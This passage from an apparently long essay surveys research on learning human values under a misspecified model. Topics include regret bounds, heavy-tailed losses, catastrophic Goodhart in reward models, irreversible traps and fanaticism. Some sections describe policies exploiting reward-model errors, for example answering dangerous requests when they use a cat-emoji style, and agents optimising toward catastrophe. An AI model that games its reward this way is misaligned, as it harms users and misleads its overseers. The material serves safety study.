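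A designer can also choose a weaker model that is more likely to be true. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the person is learning and that their average regret falls to zero. In the simplest case, where the same choice comes up repeatedly, the system can find the person's best action by copying their last choice. Over T rounds with rewards between 0 and 1, it loses at most 1 more in total than the person does.

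However, no algorithm can reliably learn the size of the rewards from such a person. Someone who has settled on their favourite option behaves the same way whether the alternative is slightly worse or disastrous. The system learns what to do in familiar situations, but it doesn't learn the regrets it would need to decide whether to ask about a new plan. With a stronger assumption about how people's choices reflect their estimates of the rewards, the system can also learn the size of the rewards, but it again depends on that assumption being right.

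### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Many systems learn a reward model from ratings or comparisons and then search for the policy that scores best. Designers usually check that the model's average error is small. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study when a small average error guarantees low regret.

Low regret is guaranteed if the data include every action in every situation and the average error is small enough. The rarer the rarest action in the data, the smaller the error must be. In a one-step problem where that action makes up one in a million of the examples, guaranteeing a regret below 10% of the possible range requires an average error below about 0.00000007 of the reward range. Fluri and colleagues show that no guarantee of this form can allow a much larger error. The calculation divides the average error by the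 rarest action's share of the data, much as one would divide an averaged bound by a rare user's prior weight.

At any realistic level of error, a harmful policy can go unnoticed. Suppose the allowed average error is 1%, and some harmful behaviour makes up less than 1% of the data. A reward model could score everything else correctly, give this behaviour the highest possible score, and still stay within the allowed error. The policy that scored best would then be the harmful one. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests, except when it can answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 100 such styles with no overlap, at least one must make up no more than 1% of the data, however the designer collects it.

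Penalising the policy for straying from its starting point doesn't remove the problem in general. But these results concern what could happen, and Fluri and colleagues don't estimate how often training would produce such a reward model. A designer can also search for the failures by letting the policy optimise, collecting ratings of its behaviour and retraining the reward model. This helps only if someone rates the behaviour before it causes harm.

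Lee and colleagues prove a related limit that applies to every learning algorithm. Let the true reward lie outside the system's class, and let ε be the average squared error of the closest reward function in that class. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rarer of two actions makes up 1/m of the data. For any algorithm, their proof constructs a problem in which the expected regret is at least

√(mε) / (4√2) + √(m × log₂(size of the class) / N) / 48

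where N is the number of ratings. (The result requires ε to be at most 1/(32m), and N to be large enough.) The second term shrinks as ratings accumulate, but the first doesn't. With a typical error of 0.01, so that ε = 0.0001, the first term is about 0.0025 if both actions are equally common and about 0.018 if one makes up only 1% of the data.

The difficult problem changes as N grows, with the errors spread over more situations. A fixed problem with few situations could still become easy with enough data. But the limit applies even to an algorithm that knows every reward function that might be true, because the part of the reward that the class leaves out affects too many situations, by too little in each, for the algorithm to detect it from the ratings.

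### Promises that don't need a true hypothesis

If the hypothesis class will always leave something out, a designer may want a guarantee that holds even when no hypothesis is true. A modest one is that, in the long run, the system does no worse than it could by playing safe. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, finds that ordinary Bayesian learners fail to meet even this guarantee in many problems.

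A betting game that Gelb describes shows how. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes. A bettor named Bob wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't, and he may refuse to bet. His opponent, Omega, predicts Bob's answers and asks a question that he will get wrong if there is one. Bob has only a 1 in 4 chance of being right about both, so his average result is

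0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −$0.475

Bob could guarantee himself 0 by refusing to bet. But if every hypothesis he considers gives him an even chance of winning, he attributes his losses to bad luck and keeps betting.

Lanzani's solution makes the learner more cautious when its models fit badly. For each model, the learner judges an action by its worst result under nearby distributions, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model. Its level of caution is the average misfit per round divided by a constant k. Misfit is how much higher the log-likelihood of the data is under a flexible alternative than under the learner's models.

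Each of Bob's bets adds about 0.13 to the total misfit, and he refuses to bet whenever his caution is above about 0.09. While he refuses, the average misfit falls, so he eventually bets again. With k = 0.1, he bets in about 7% of rounds in the long run and loses an average of $0.033 per round. The designer can bring the loss as close to zero as they like by choosing a smaller k. If Bob's models are right, the average misfit and his caution both shrink toward zero. Lanzani proves that this rule can get within any chosen margin of the safe payoff, and that it adds almost no long-run loss when the models are nearly right. Rules that are consistently much stricter or much more lenient fail to provide one of these two guarantees in some problems.

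However, Bob becomes cautious only after losing some bets, and the guarantee concerns his long-run average. If C is right about the plan and a system carries it out, the system will have had no warning from a record of accurate predictions about old files.

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which leave some probabilities open, can make a system cautious from the start. In Gelb's version of the game, a second bettor leaves open how Omega chooses the question, judges each bet by the worst possibility and refuses to bet. Similarly, in the old-files example, suppose A puts the share of files the person throws away anywhere from 70% to 90%, and C puts it anywhere from 50% to 80%. The real figure of 75% is compatible with both, so the person's everyday choices can't rule out C, and the system still has a reason to ask before acting.

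Critics can object that this takes as much knowledge as writing an accurate hypothesis. If C had allowed only 50% to 70%, the data would still have ruled it out, though more slowly. The second bettor avoids Bob's losses because someone thought to leave Omega's method open. If the method had been fixed and something else left open, she would have lost money too. Leaving everything open isn't a solution, because the worst case is then equally bad for every action and the system has no basis for choosing. The objection is partly right, since the designer must still guess which details are doubtful. But the designer can leave a range wide wherever widening it wouldn't change the decision.

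## When possible losses have no upper limit

Most of the guarantees so far assume that losses have an upper limit. Theorems about learning usually assume rewards between 0 and 1, and no regret in the act-or-ask example exceeds 10,000. Human values have no obvious limit, since for almost any bad outcome we can describe one that is twice as bad. Critics of averaging worry that very large losses can then determine the average even when their probabilities are too small for anyone to estimate. Defenders reply that real losses do have a limit, even if nobody knows what it is.

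Losses are heavy-tailed if the probability of a loss falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A heavy tail can appear in the losses across value hypotheses, in the error of a learned reward function, or in the regret of one algorithm over repeated runs with the same user.

### An average that depends on where the list stops

Suppose the designer replaces B and C with an infinite list of hypotheses, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Hypothesis k has prior weight 0.05 × 2^−k, and acting has regret 2^k under it. A keeps its weight of 0.95, and asking still has regret 1 under A and 0 otherwise.

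The weights add up to 1 as they should. But each hypothesis is half as probable as the one before and twice as bad, so each adds the same amount to the average:

BR(act) = 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + … = ∞

In practice, a designer has to end the list of hypotheses somewhere. If it ends at k = 10, acting has an average regret of 0.5, lower than the 0.95 for asking. If it ends at k = 20, acting has an average regret of 1.0, so asking is better. The ten extra hypotheses have a combined probability of about 1 in 20,000, so two designers can agree about nearly every user and still choose opposite policies.

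Testing on real users doesn't settle the matter, because the average regret of acting tends to rise with sample size. It would typically be about 0.3 among a thousand users, 0.8 among a million and 1.3 among a billion. Larger samples contain rarer users, who lose more.

Evidence about the particular user may not help either. Suppose the user does something that is ten times less likely under every numbered hypothesis than under A. Bayes' rule then shrinks all the contributions by about the same factor, and an endless sum of equal amounts is still infinite. The point where asking becomes better than acting moves from k = 19 to k = 190, where the regret is about 10^57. The average would become finite only if the evidence counted more and more strongly against the more extreme hypotheses. Everyday choices about files probably don't provide such evidence.

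### Robustness bounds that stop working

Even a finite average can be fragile. Suppose the regret of acting under hypothesis k is 1.5^k instead of 2^k. The average is then 0.15, so acting looks much better than asking. But several of the earlier methods of allowing for a wrong prior no longer give a finite limit.

The total variation limit fails because the range of regrets is now infinite. Moving one user in a billion to a bad enough hypothesis can raise the average by any amount. The standard deviation in the chi-squared limit is infinite too, because the squared regrets grow by a factor of 2.25 at each step while the weights only halve. Acting has an infinite score under contamination for any ε above zero.

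The formula for a KL ball fails as well, because the average of exp(R/λ) is infinite for every λ. An adversary who wants to raise the average regret by 10 using hypothesis k alone has to give it a weight of about 10/1.5^k. This requires a radius of about 0.0007 at k = 30 and only 0.000014 at k = 40. The required radius keeps shrinking as k grows, so even the smallest ball contains priors with arbitrarily large average regret. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. They also show that with light tails, the worst average in the ball is finite and approaches the ordinary average as the radius shrinks to zero.

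If acting has an infinite score and asking has limited regret, the system will ask at every radius. A defender of these methods could say that this is sensible and that the infinite score is a useful warning. But the designer can then no longer use the radius to express how much they doubt the prior.

The density-ratio limit still gives a finite bound. If no hypothesis is more than five times as common as the designer thought, the average regret of acting is at most 0.75. CVaR also stays finite, and the average over the worst 5% of cases is 3. Both are finite because they only multiply the stated weights by a limited factor. But the designer has to believe that this limit holds even for hypotheses with a probability of one in a trillion, and it's hard to see what could justify that.

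For learning systems, Simchowitz and colleagues extend their bound on the reward lost to a wrong prior to cases where rewards have no limit. They replace the largest possible gap between the best and worst actions with the average gap among the most extreme users, who make up a fraction 2H × TV of all users, where H is the number of decisions. This requires only that the average gap be finite, but the size of the bound depends on the tail. With two actions, ten decisions and a TV of 0.0005, the fraction is 1%. If each action's average reward varies across users with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the gap in the bound is at most the difference between the two prior means plus about 20 times the scale σ of the variation. Exponential tails with scale ν add about another 53ν.

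With heavier tails, improving the prior helps less. If the chance of a gap larger than x falls as 1/x², the bound shrinks only with the square root of TV, so reducing TV to a hundredth of its value reduces the bound only to a tenth. These conditions also apply to the real distribution of users' values, so a designer can't meet them just by stating a prior with light tails.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

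The economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails arise naturally when people learn from limited data, so the endless list may be less contrived than it seems. He was writing about climate change, where the worst outcomes lie outside anything on record.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) defines Y as the change in the logarithm of consumption over roughly two centuries, after subtracting climate damage. In its main example, Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean and an unknown standard deviation s. The prior on s is proportional to s^−k and is updated on n past observations.

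Under a very wide distribution, each observation has a probability density of roughly 1/s, so the likelihood of n observations falls only as s^−n for large s. The posterior on s therefore falls as s^−(n+k). Each normal distribution in the model has thin tails, but averaging them over this posterior produces a Student-t distribution with a fat tail, in which the density of a fall of size y shrinks only as y^−(n+k).

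Weitzman then asks how much people today should give up to provide one extra unit of consumption in the future. Under a standard utility function, the value of that unit after a fall of size y is proportional to e^(ηy), where η measures aversion to risk. The exponential eventually outgrows any power of y, so the expected value is infinite. With n + k = 20 and η = 2, for example, the product y^−20 × e^(2y) falls until y = 10 and then rises without limit. More observations move the turning point to a larger y but never remove it. This result became known as the dismal theorem.

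Weitzman points out that an analyst can cut off a thin-tailed distribution somewhere and still have a good approximation, but this is not assured with fat tails. Weitzman (2011) later emphasized these basic ideas more than the technical details of the theorem.

For a system that learns values, the unknown scale could be how strongly someone feels about losses they have never faced. The parallel with Weitzman's model is imperfect, because the infinity there comes from the exponential. If regret itself followed a Student-t distribution, its average would be finite after a few observations, but the KL-ball formula would still fail.

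### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, accepted the mathematics but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that many kinds of uncertainty don't meet the theorem's conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) gives a simple version that shows why. It assumes that near zero consumption, utility is proportional to −c^(1−α) and the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k. (This k is a new exponent, and a lower one means a fatter tail.) Expected utility is finite if k + 2 is greater than α, so it is finite for α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but infinite for α = 3.5 and k = 1. A fat tail is therefore not enough to produce the result unless utility also falls fast enough towards minus infinity.

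Nordhaus finds that last assumption unrealistic. A society with such a utility function should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. He also looked at historical collapses in consumption and found that the tail of their distribution was too thin for the theorem to apply, although past collapses are weak evidence about the unprecedented ones that worried Weitzman.

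His most useful suggestion for a designer is to repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer events and see whether the recommended policy settles down. An engineer planning for earthquakes might first consider only those with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and conclude that buildings should stand 100 metres from a fault. The engineer then includes rarer earthquakes. If the recommended distance settles down, the rarer earthquakes may matter, but a best policy exists. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, no best policy exists.

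Nordhaus adds that the decision can stop changing as hypotheses are added, even when the expected loss doesn't converge. In the endless list with regrets of 2^k, for example, asking is the better choice at every cut-off above 19. But the decision never stops changing if the regrets are 4^k and acting is disastrous under odd-numbered hypotheses while asking is disastrous under even-numbered ones. From k = 5 onwards, every extra hypothesis reverses the decision. The system asks if the list stops at 5, acts if it stops at 6, and asks again if it stops at 7.

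### Putting a limit on losses

The obvious remedy is to assume that no regret can exceed some limit L. Every average is then finite, and the total variation bound applies again.

The decision then depends on L, as it previously depended on the cut-off. In the example with regrets of 2^k, acting has a lower average regret than asking only if L is below about 262,000. The designer therefore has to judge whether the worst possible outcome is more than about 262,000 times as bad as a short delay. Weitzman has the same difficulty, because he makes his model finite with a parameter similar to the value of a statistical life, but applied to the extinction of civilisation, and his conclusions depend heavily on the size of that parameter. The restored robustness bounds can also be too loose to use. With L at 262,000 and a total variation distance of 0.00009, the total variation bound adds about 24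 to an average that is close to 1.

A limit also assumes that once a loss reaches L, people don't care whether it gets worse. If L is low enough that destroying one irreplaceable archive reaches it, the system has no reason to prefer destroying one archive to destroying ten. A high limit seems reasonable for one person's files, because there is only so much to lose. It's less convincing for harms to many people, because a limit on the total would eventually make additional victims count for nothing. A limit for each person avoids this, but the total can then grow with the number of people affected.

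Kwa and colleagues describe a similar problem in training. A stock-trading system with a cap on its rewards would have no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. But in Atari games, researchers routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1, and the systems still learn what the researchers want. Limiting a reward does little harm when its exact size wasn't important.

### When the errors in a learned reward are heavy-tailed

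The losses themselves may be modest and the system's estimate of them may still have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues study this in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to score well on a reward function learned from people's judgements. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the training maximises

average of U − β × KL(new policy, original model)

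Here the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error. The penalty is supposed to keep the model close to responses on which the learned reward is accurate.

If the original model's scores have a heavy tail, the penalty can't guarantee this. Suppose the chance of a score above t is t^−3, and a policy adds 10 to the average score by sometimes giving responses that score above t. It needs such responses in a fraction 10/t of cases. With t = 1,000, that is 1% of cases, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. With t = 100,000, it is one case in 10,000, and the divergence is about 0.002. The policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time but occasionally gives a response with an extremely high score. If the high scores come from error, the responses are no more valuable on average than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart,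 after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The same trick fails with light tails. If the chance of a score above t were e^−t, the divergence would stay near 10 for large t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then reducing β towards zero raises the average true value without limit.

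Independence is a strong condition, and they think real reward models violate it. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from error, so selecting for them never gets the average true value much above 1. This kind of dependence between error and true value may explain why earlier researchers saw true quality fall when they optimised too hard against small reward models, even if the tails were light.

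To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores for the chat responses looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random text. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous.

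Samples of this size provide little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring text directly. The best text they found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

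This is reasonable evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. But the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and a reward based on something like profits could have a much heavier tail. The theorem also shows only that bad policies with a small penalty exist. Whether training produces one depends on the training process, and Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely grow together. They note that a bounded reward would prevent this failure. That wouldn't prevent the failures Fluri and colleagues describe, which don't depend on heavy tails.

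### Bad luck in the first few decisions

A system can also have heavy-tailed regret with one fixed user and ordinary rewards, because its results depend on luck. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms that choose repeatedly among actions with unknown average rewards. The best of them have expected regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions T, at the lowest possible rate. Thompson sampling achieves this in many standard problems.

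Fan and Glynn prove that, for most continuous reward distributions, such an algorithm's regret exceeds x with probability roughly 1/x, for x up to values proportional to T. The algorithm does well in almost every run, but in a few it chooses badly for nearly the whole task.

The failures come from bad luck with the best action. Return to the assistant that writes summaries, and suppose that the new format has an average rating of 0.6 and the familiar one 0.5, with normally distributed noise. If the early ratings of the new format happen to average z, which is below 0.5, the algorithm will try that format only about ln(T)/d(z, 0.5) times. Here d is the KL divergence between reward distributions with the two averages. The probability that so many ratings average z, when the real average is 0.6, is about

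exp(−d(z, 0.6) × ln(T)/d(z, 0.5)) = T^(−d(z, 0.6)/d(z, 0.5))

With normal noise, d is proportional to the squared difference between the averages. The ratio in the exponent is 1.21 for z = −0.5 and 1.02 for z = −9.5, and it approaches 1 as z falls further. The algorithm therefore has roughly a 1/T chance of failing for most of the task. Overrating the familiar format is much less dangerous, because the algorithm keeps using it and would stay wrong only if it had good luck on a large share of its decisions.

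A probability of 1/x means that each doubling of the possible regret adds about the same amount to the average, as each hypothesis did in the endless list. The sum is finite only because the task ends. Measures that give more weight to large losses grow much faster with T. Fan and Glynn show that the average squared regret grows at least roughly in proportion to T. If we ignore constants, the square root of that average is at least about 1,000 over a million decisions, while the logarithm of T is about 14.

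Yes-or-no feedback is somewhat safer. If users like the new format 60% of the time and the familiar one 50% of the time, the tail exponent for one standard algorithm is about 1.3 instead of 1. If they like the new format 90% of the time, it is about 3.3. The tail is heaviest when the two best actions are nearly equal, and each mistake then loses little. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to much broader classes of rewards and show that the condition behind the 1/x tail fails for the class of all rewards within a fixed range, so bounded rewards don't always lead to such a heavy tail.

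Underestimating the noise makes large regrets even more likely. If the designer assumes normal noise with variance σ² but the real variance is σ₀², Fan and Glynn find that with two actions the exponent becomes σ²/σ₀², including for Thompson sampling with normal priors. When the real variance is twice the assumed one, the chance of a regret above x falls only as 1/√x, and expected regret grows roughly as √T instead of ln T. The system can therefore have a reasonable prior over average rewards and still lose its averaged guarantee, because it gives too much weight to a few unlucky ratings.

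More exploration makes very large regrets less likely. Fan and Glynn show that multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b changes the tail of the regret distribution from 1/x to 1/x^(1+b) or lighter. With b = 1, the chance of a regret above 10,000 falls from roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, ignoring constants. The algorithm can also tolerate a real variance up to twice the assumed one. They also prove that no algorithm can have the lighter tail in every problem without raising its expected regret by at least the same factor, so a designer who chooses b = 1 has to accept about twice the average regret.

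## Rare hypotheses under which one mistake is irreversible

If losses are bounded, their average is finite, so a designer can promise that a system's Bayesian regret will stay below some figure. But that figure doesn't show whether users will suffer many small losses or a few irreversible ones. Critics of averaged guarantees worry most about irreversible losses under a rare hypothesis. Defenders reply that the average already counts those losses at their full size.

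### Two systems with the same average

In the act-or-ask example, acting has a Bayesian regret of 0.60, of which C contributes 0.1. Among a million users who match the stated prior, about 49,990 would lose 10 each and 10 would lose 10,000 each. A second system might never cause a catastrophe but mildly annoy 59,990 users, who would lose 10 each. The total loss is 599,900 in both cases, so a bound of 0.6 holds for both systems equally.

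If 10,000 is the right measure of the loss under C, a defender of averaging can say the two systems are equally good. But the second system can learn from complaints and stop annoying people. A complaint from one of the 10 users may protect others, but it comes too late for that user. A designer who reported B's 0.5 and C's 0.1 separately would at least let other people see the difference.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores each round by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, then multiplies the scores instead of averaging them. A thousand rounds at 0.999 have an average of 0.999, but their product is only about 0.37.

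### Data that never separate A from C

Suppose A and C give the same probability to everything the person does or says until the system carries out the plan. The odds of C against A then stay at 1 to 95,000 no matter how much the system observes.

More data can make acting look safer even though the person would still lose 10,000 if C is true. Suppose the person's choices eventually rule out B but barely change C's weight. The average regret of acting then falls from 0.60 to about 0.11, while the average regret of asking rises from 0.95 to about 1.

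### Why traps defeat every algorithm

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret grows in proportion to time, whatever the system does next. Its example has two possible environments. In the first, action a earns a reward of 1 per round, and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In the second, the effects of a and b are swapped.

The first action determines the regret in every round. If the system takes action a first with probability x, its expected regret over T rounds is (1 − x)T in the first environment and xT in the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no algorithm has vanishing regret per round in both. This is true even if the prior is correct. If the first environment has a probability of 99%, the best policy starts with a, and its Bayesian regret is 0.01 per round forever, which is the average of zero regret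 in the first environment and a regret of 1 per round in the second, weighted by their probabilities.

Refusing to experiment isn't a general solution, because an untried action might also lead to something permanently better. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Most regret theorems avoid the problem of irreversible mistakes. Some assume there are no traps, and others assume the system returns to its starting point after each episode. A third group, which includes Cohen and Hutter's, doesn't count damage already done. Kosoy points out that algorithms built for such guarantees, if they cover general enough environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter. This is acceptable in a simulation that can be reset, but not in surgery, where the harm can be permanent.

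### Learning from an adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy's solution lets the system delegate to an adviser who can take the same actions. In each round, the system either acts itself or delegates, and it observes what the adviser does and what happens. The designer lists N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser. Under every hypothesis, the adviser must never enter a trap and must choose a best long-run action with probability above ε in every state, but can otherwise be mediocre.

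The algorithm is a version of Thompson sampling. It draws a hypothesis and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses still on its list. If the adviser would never take the action under at least one of them, the action may lead to a trap, so the algorithm delegates to the adviser. Otherwise the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps.

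Delegating also produces the evidence that the system needs. Suppose ε is 10%, and the adviser would never take the action under some rival hypothesis. If the adviser takes it once, the system can rule out the rival. If the adviser doesn't take it in 44 delegations from the same state, that result has a probability below 1% under the hypothesis the system drew. Such evidence could distinguish A from C in the file example, because a person who controls the reorganisation would sometimes carry it out under A but never under C, even if their everyday choices are the same under both.

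Kosoy proves that regret per round falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds that matter, while the number of delegations grows in proportion to that root. Ignoring constants, a million rounds give a regret of about 0.03 per round and about 32 delegations. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε at 10%, the bound falls below 0.1 per round only after hundreds of billions of rounds, even with favourable values for the other constants.

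The prior still matters. Kosoy's theorem bounds an average over N equally likely hypotheses, and she multiplies that bound by another factor of N to get one for each hypothesis. The algorithm also discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. For a million rounds, that threshold is about 0.03, ignoring constants, so the algorithm would immediately discard a hypothesis with C's prior weight of 1 in 100,000. To keep C, the designer would have to give it much more weight, or lower the threshold and accept a weaker bound.

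Some assumption about the helper seems unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming, as in their later work, that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. Kosoy's system can do better than its adviser, but her theorem doesn't apply if even one in a thousand of the adviser's approvals is a mistake that leads to a trap.

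### A false warning that the agent never tests

A catastrophic hypothesis can do harm even if it is false. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward and gives some weight to every computable environment. Its prior therefore contains a grain of truth whenever the real environment is computable.

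Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior" for any routine that a computer could follow, such as filling in the same form every day. The prior combines two descriptions of the world. The first is an ordinary mixture of all computable environments. The second makes the same predictions while the agent keeps to the routine, but predicts a reward of 0 forever after any departure. The prior weights the second over the first by 1 to ε. Following the routine never changes these odds, because both descriptions predict the same observations.

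With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected value of departing from the routine is at most

(1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 < ε

The agent therefore keeps to any routine it expects to be worth more than ε. With ε = 0.01, it would stick with a routine worth 0.02 even if a different action would earn the maximum reward of 1 forever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to other classes of environments by pairing each environment with a much more heavily weighted variant that punishes departures from the routine.

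*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can help. A system that sampled the ordinary description about 1% of the time would eventually leave the routine and, if the warning were false, find that nothing terrible happened. But if the warning were true, the same experiment would destroy everything the system was meant to protect. The system can't find out which case it is in by behaving safely.

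A person can sometimes test the warning for the system. If an adviser departs from the routine without harm, the system can reject the warning without taking the risk itself. Pessimistic agents with mentors rely on similar help. An adviser can't help this way if asking is also forbidden, as it is under hypothesis D, where the question reveals someone's hiding place.

### When one per cent decides

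Philosophers study a related problem called moral uncertainty, or uncertainty about which ethical theory is right. A common proposal is to score each action under every theory, weight each score by one's confidence in that theory, and choose the action with the highest average. Critics say this leads to fanaticism, in which a theory that hardly anyone believes determines the decision because it assigns enormous stakes.

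*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. The left room has a 50% chance of containing four people, and the right room contains one person, whom the robot can see. The robot's utilitarian theory favours the left room because it could save two people there on average, but its deontological theory imposes a very strong duty to help the visible person.

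| | Utilitarian score (weight 0.99) | Deontological score (weight 0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, although it is 99% confident in the theory that favours going left. It would still go right if the deontological theory had a weight of only 1 in 9,000. Szabo and colleagues prove that averaging is fanatical in the most extreme sense they define.

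### The price of ignoring long shots

Defenders of averaging reply that the alternatives are worse. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone certain to live one more year. A devil offers to exchange that year for a 0.999 chance of ten years, then for a 0.999² chance of 100 years, and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, the chance of getting anything is below 1 in 10^21.

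Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every exchange, and timid to think that, at some point, no increase in the prize could make up for a tiny fall in its probability. Anyone who rejects both must deny that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. The same choice arises for harms, where Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially hard to accept.

Timidity also makes decisions depend on remote events. If total value has an upper limit, the importance of helping someone today depends on how close past events have brought the world to that limit. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, objects that a choice between two charities could then depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Similarly, if an AI assistant put a limit on total harm, its care with one user's photographs would depend on how many strangers had already lost theirs. Philosophers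 still dispute this argument. Russell (2021) examines it critically in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Wilkinson has since defended its premises in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

Wilkinson also doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. He also argues that many people making many decisions can expect some long shots to succeed, even though one person may make too few decisions to expect that. This reply is stronger for a widely used system. With 100 million users, C would be true of about 1,000, so nobody could dismiss it as something that will never happen. But if C depends on a fact that all the users share, the reply is weaker, because either everyone suffers the loss or no one does.

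Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism requires stakes that can grow without limit. If regret cannot exceed 10,000, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion adds at most 0.00001 to the average regret. Letting C influence the decision is therefore much less extreme than accepting all of the devil's exchanges. But Beckstead and Thomas show that a limit is hard to maintain under moral uncertainty. If an agent maximises expected utility and respects every point on which its theories agree, its utility is a weighted sum of theirs. If even one theory's utility has no limit, the sum normally has none either, however small that theory's positive weight.

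### Rescaling the stakes

Another response is to change the scale. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for rescaling every theory's scores to have the same variance, so that only the theories' weights make some more influential than others. With two options, every theory that ranks one above the other then has the same gap between their scores. In the act-or-ask example, the system would choose the option that is better under hypotheses with more than half the total weight. It would carry out the plan even if C had a probability of 40%.

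*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) recommends this method for theories that share no common scale. A and C seem to share one, because the same person can say how many short delays they would accept to avoid losing an irreplaceable file. Szabo and colleagues likewise reject rescaling theories that already share a scale. They suggest ranking actions by their median score, or by the mean after removing extreme scores. Ranking by the median also permits the plan when C has a probability of 40%.

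MacAskill and colleagues also suggest dividing one's confidence between several scales. Suppose the designer gives 1% probability to a scale on which a delay under A matters as much as the catastrophe under C. The average regret of asking rises to about 96, while that of acting stays at 0.60, so the system acts. An unlikely scale now determines the decision, as an unlikely hypothesis did before. MacAskill and colleagues' main reply to the fanaticism objection is that the problem also arises with ordinary factual uncertainty, so it isn't a special reason to reject averaging over moral theories.

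### Ignoring small probabilities

A designer could instead ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, though the result depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. With a threshold of one in a million, the system considers C. But if the designer divides C into 100 equally likely hypotheses, one for each type of irreplaceable file, each has a probability of one in ten million and the system ignores them all.

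Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which sets aside a fixed fraction of the worst and best cases and uses them only to break ties. This is nearly the opposite of CVaR, which counts only the worst cases. If the fraction is 1 in 10,000, C is set aside and acting has an average regret of about 0.5, so the system acts. A system that ignores the small risk in each action can also become likely to cause a disaster after many actions.

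### One wrong value among a million

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows why close agreement with human values can't rule out a hypothesis like C. The paper studies an agent whose value function matches people's values in nearly every state of the world. It calls that function catastrophic if, however the agent optimises it, enough optimisation brings human value down to its lowest possible level.

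In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, so there are four possible states. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The agent agrees with people about the other three states but values the crash at 1, so it steers towards the crash.

Cross and colleagues prove that if no state is perfect for people and the states differ in value, there is always a catastrophic function that disagrees with people's values about only one state. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so an agent could match people's values in more than 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst one. If people regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic function generally has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more. When states vary continuously, catastrophic functions exist however strict the test of average agreement is, because a function with a narrow enough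 spike at the worst point can pass it.

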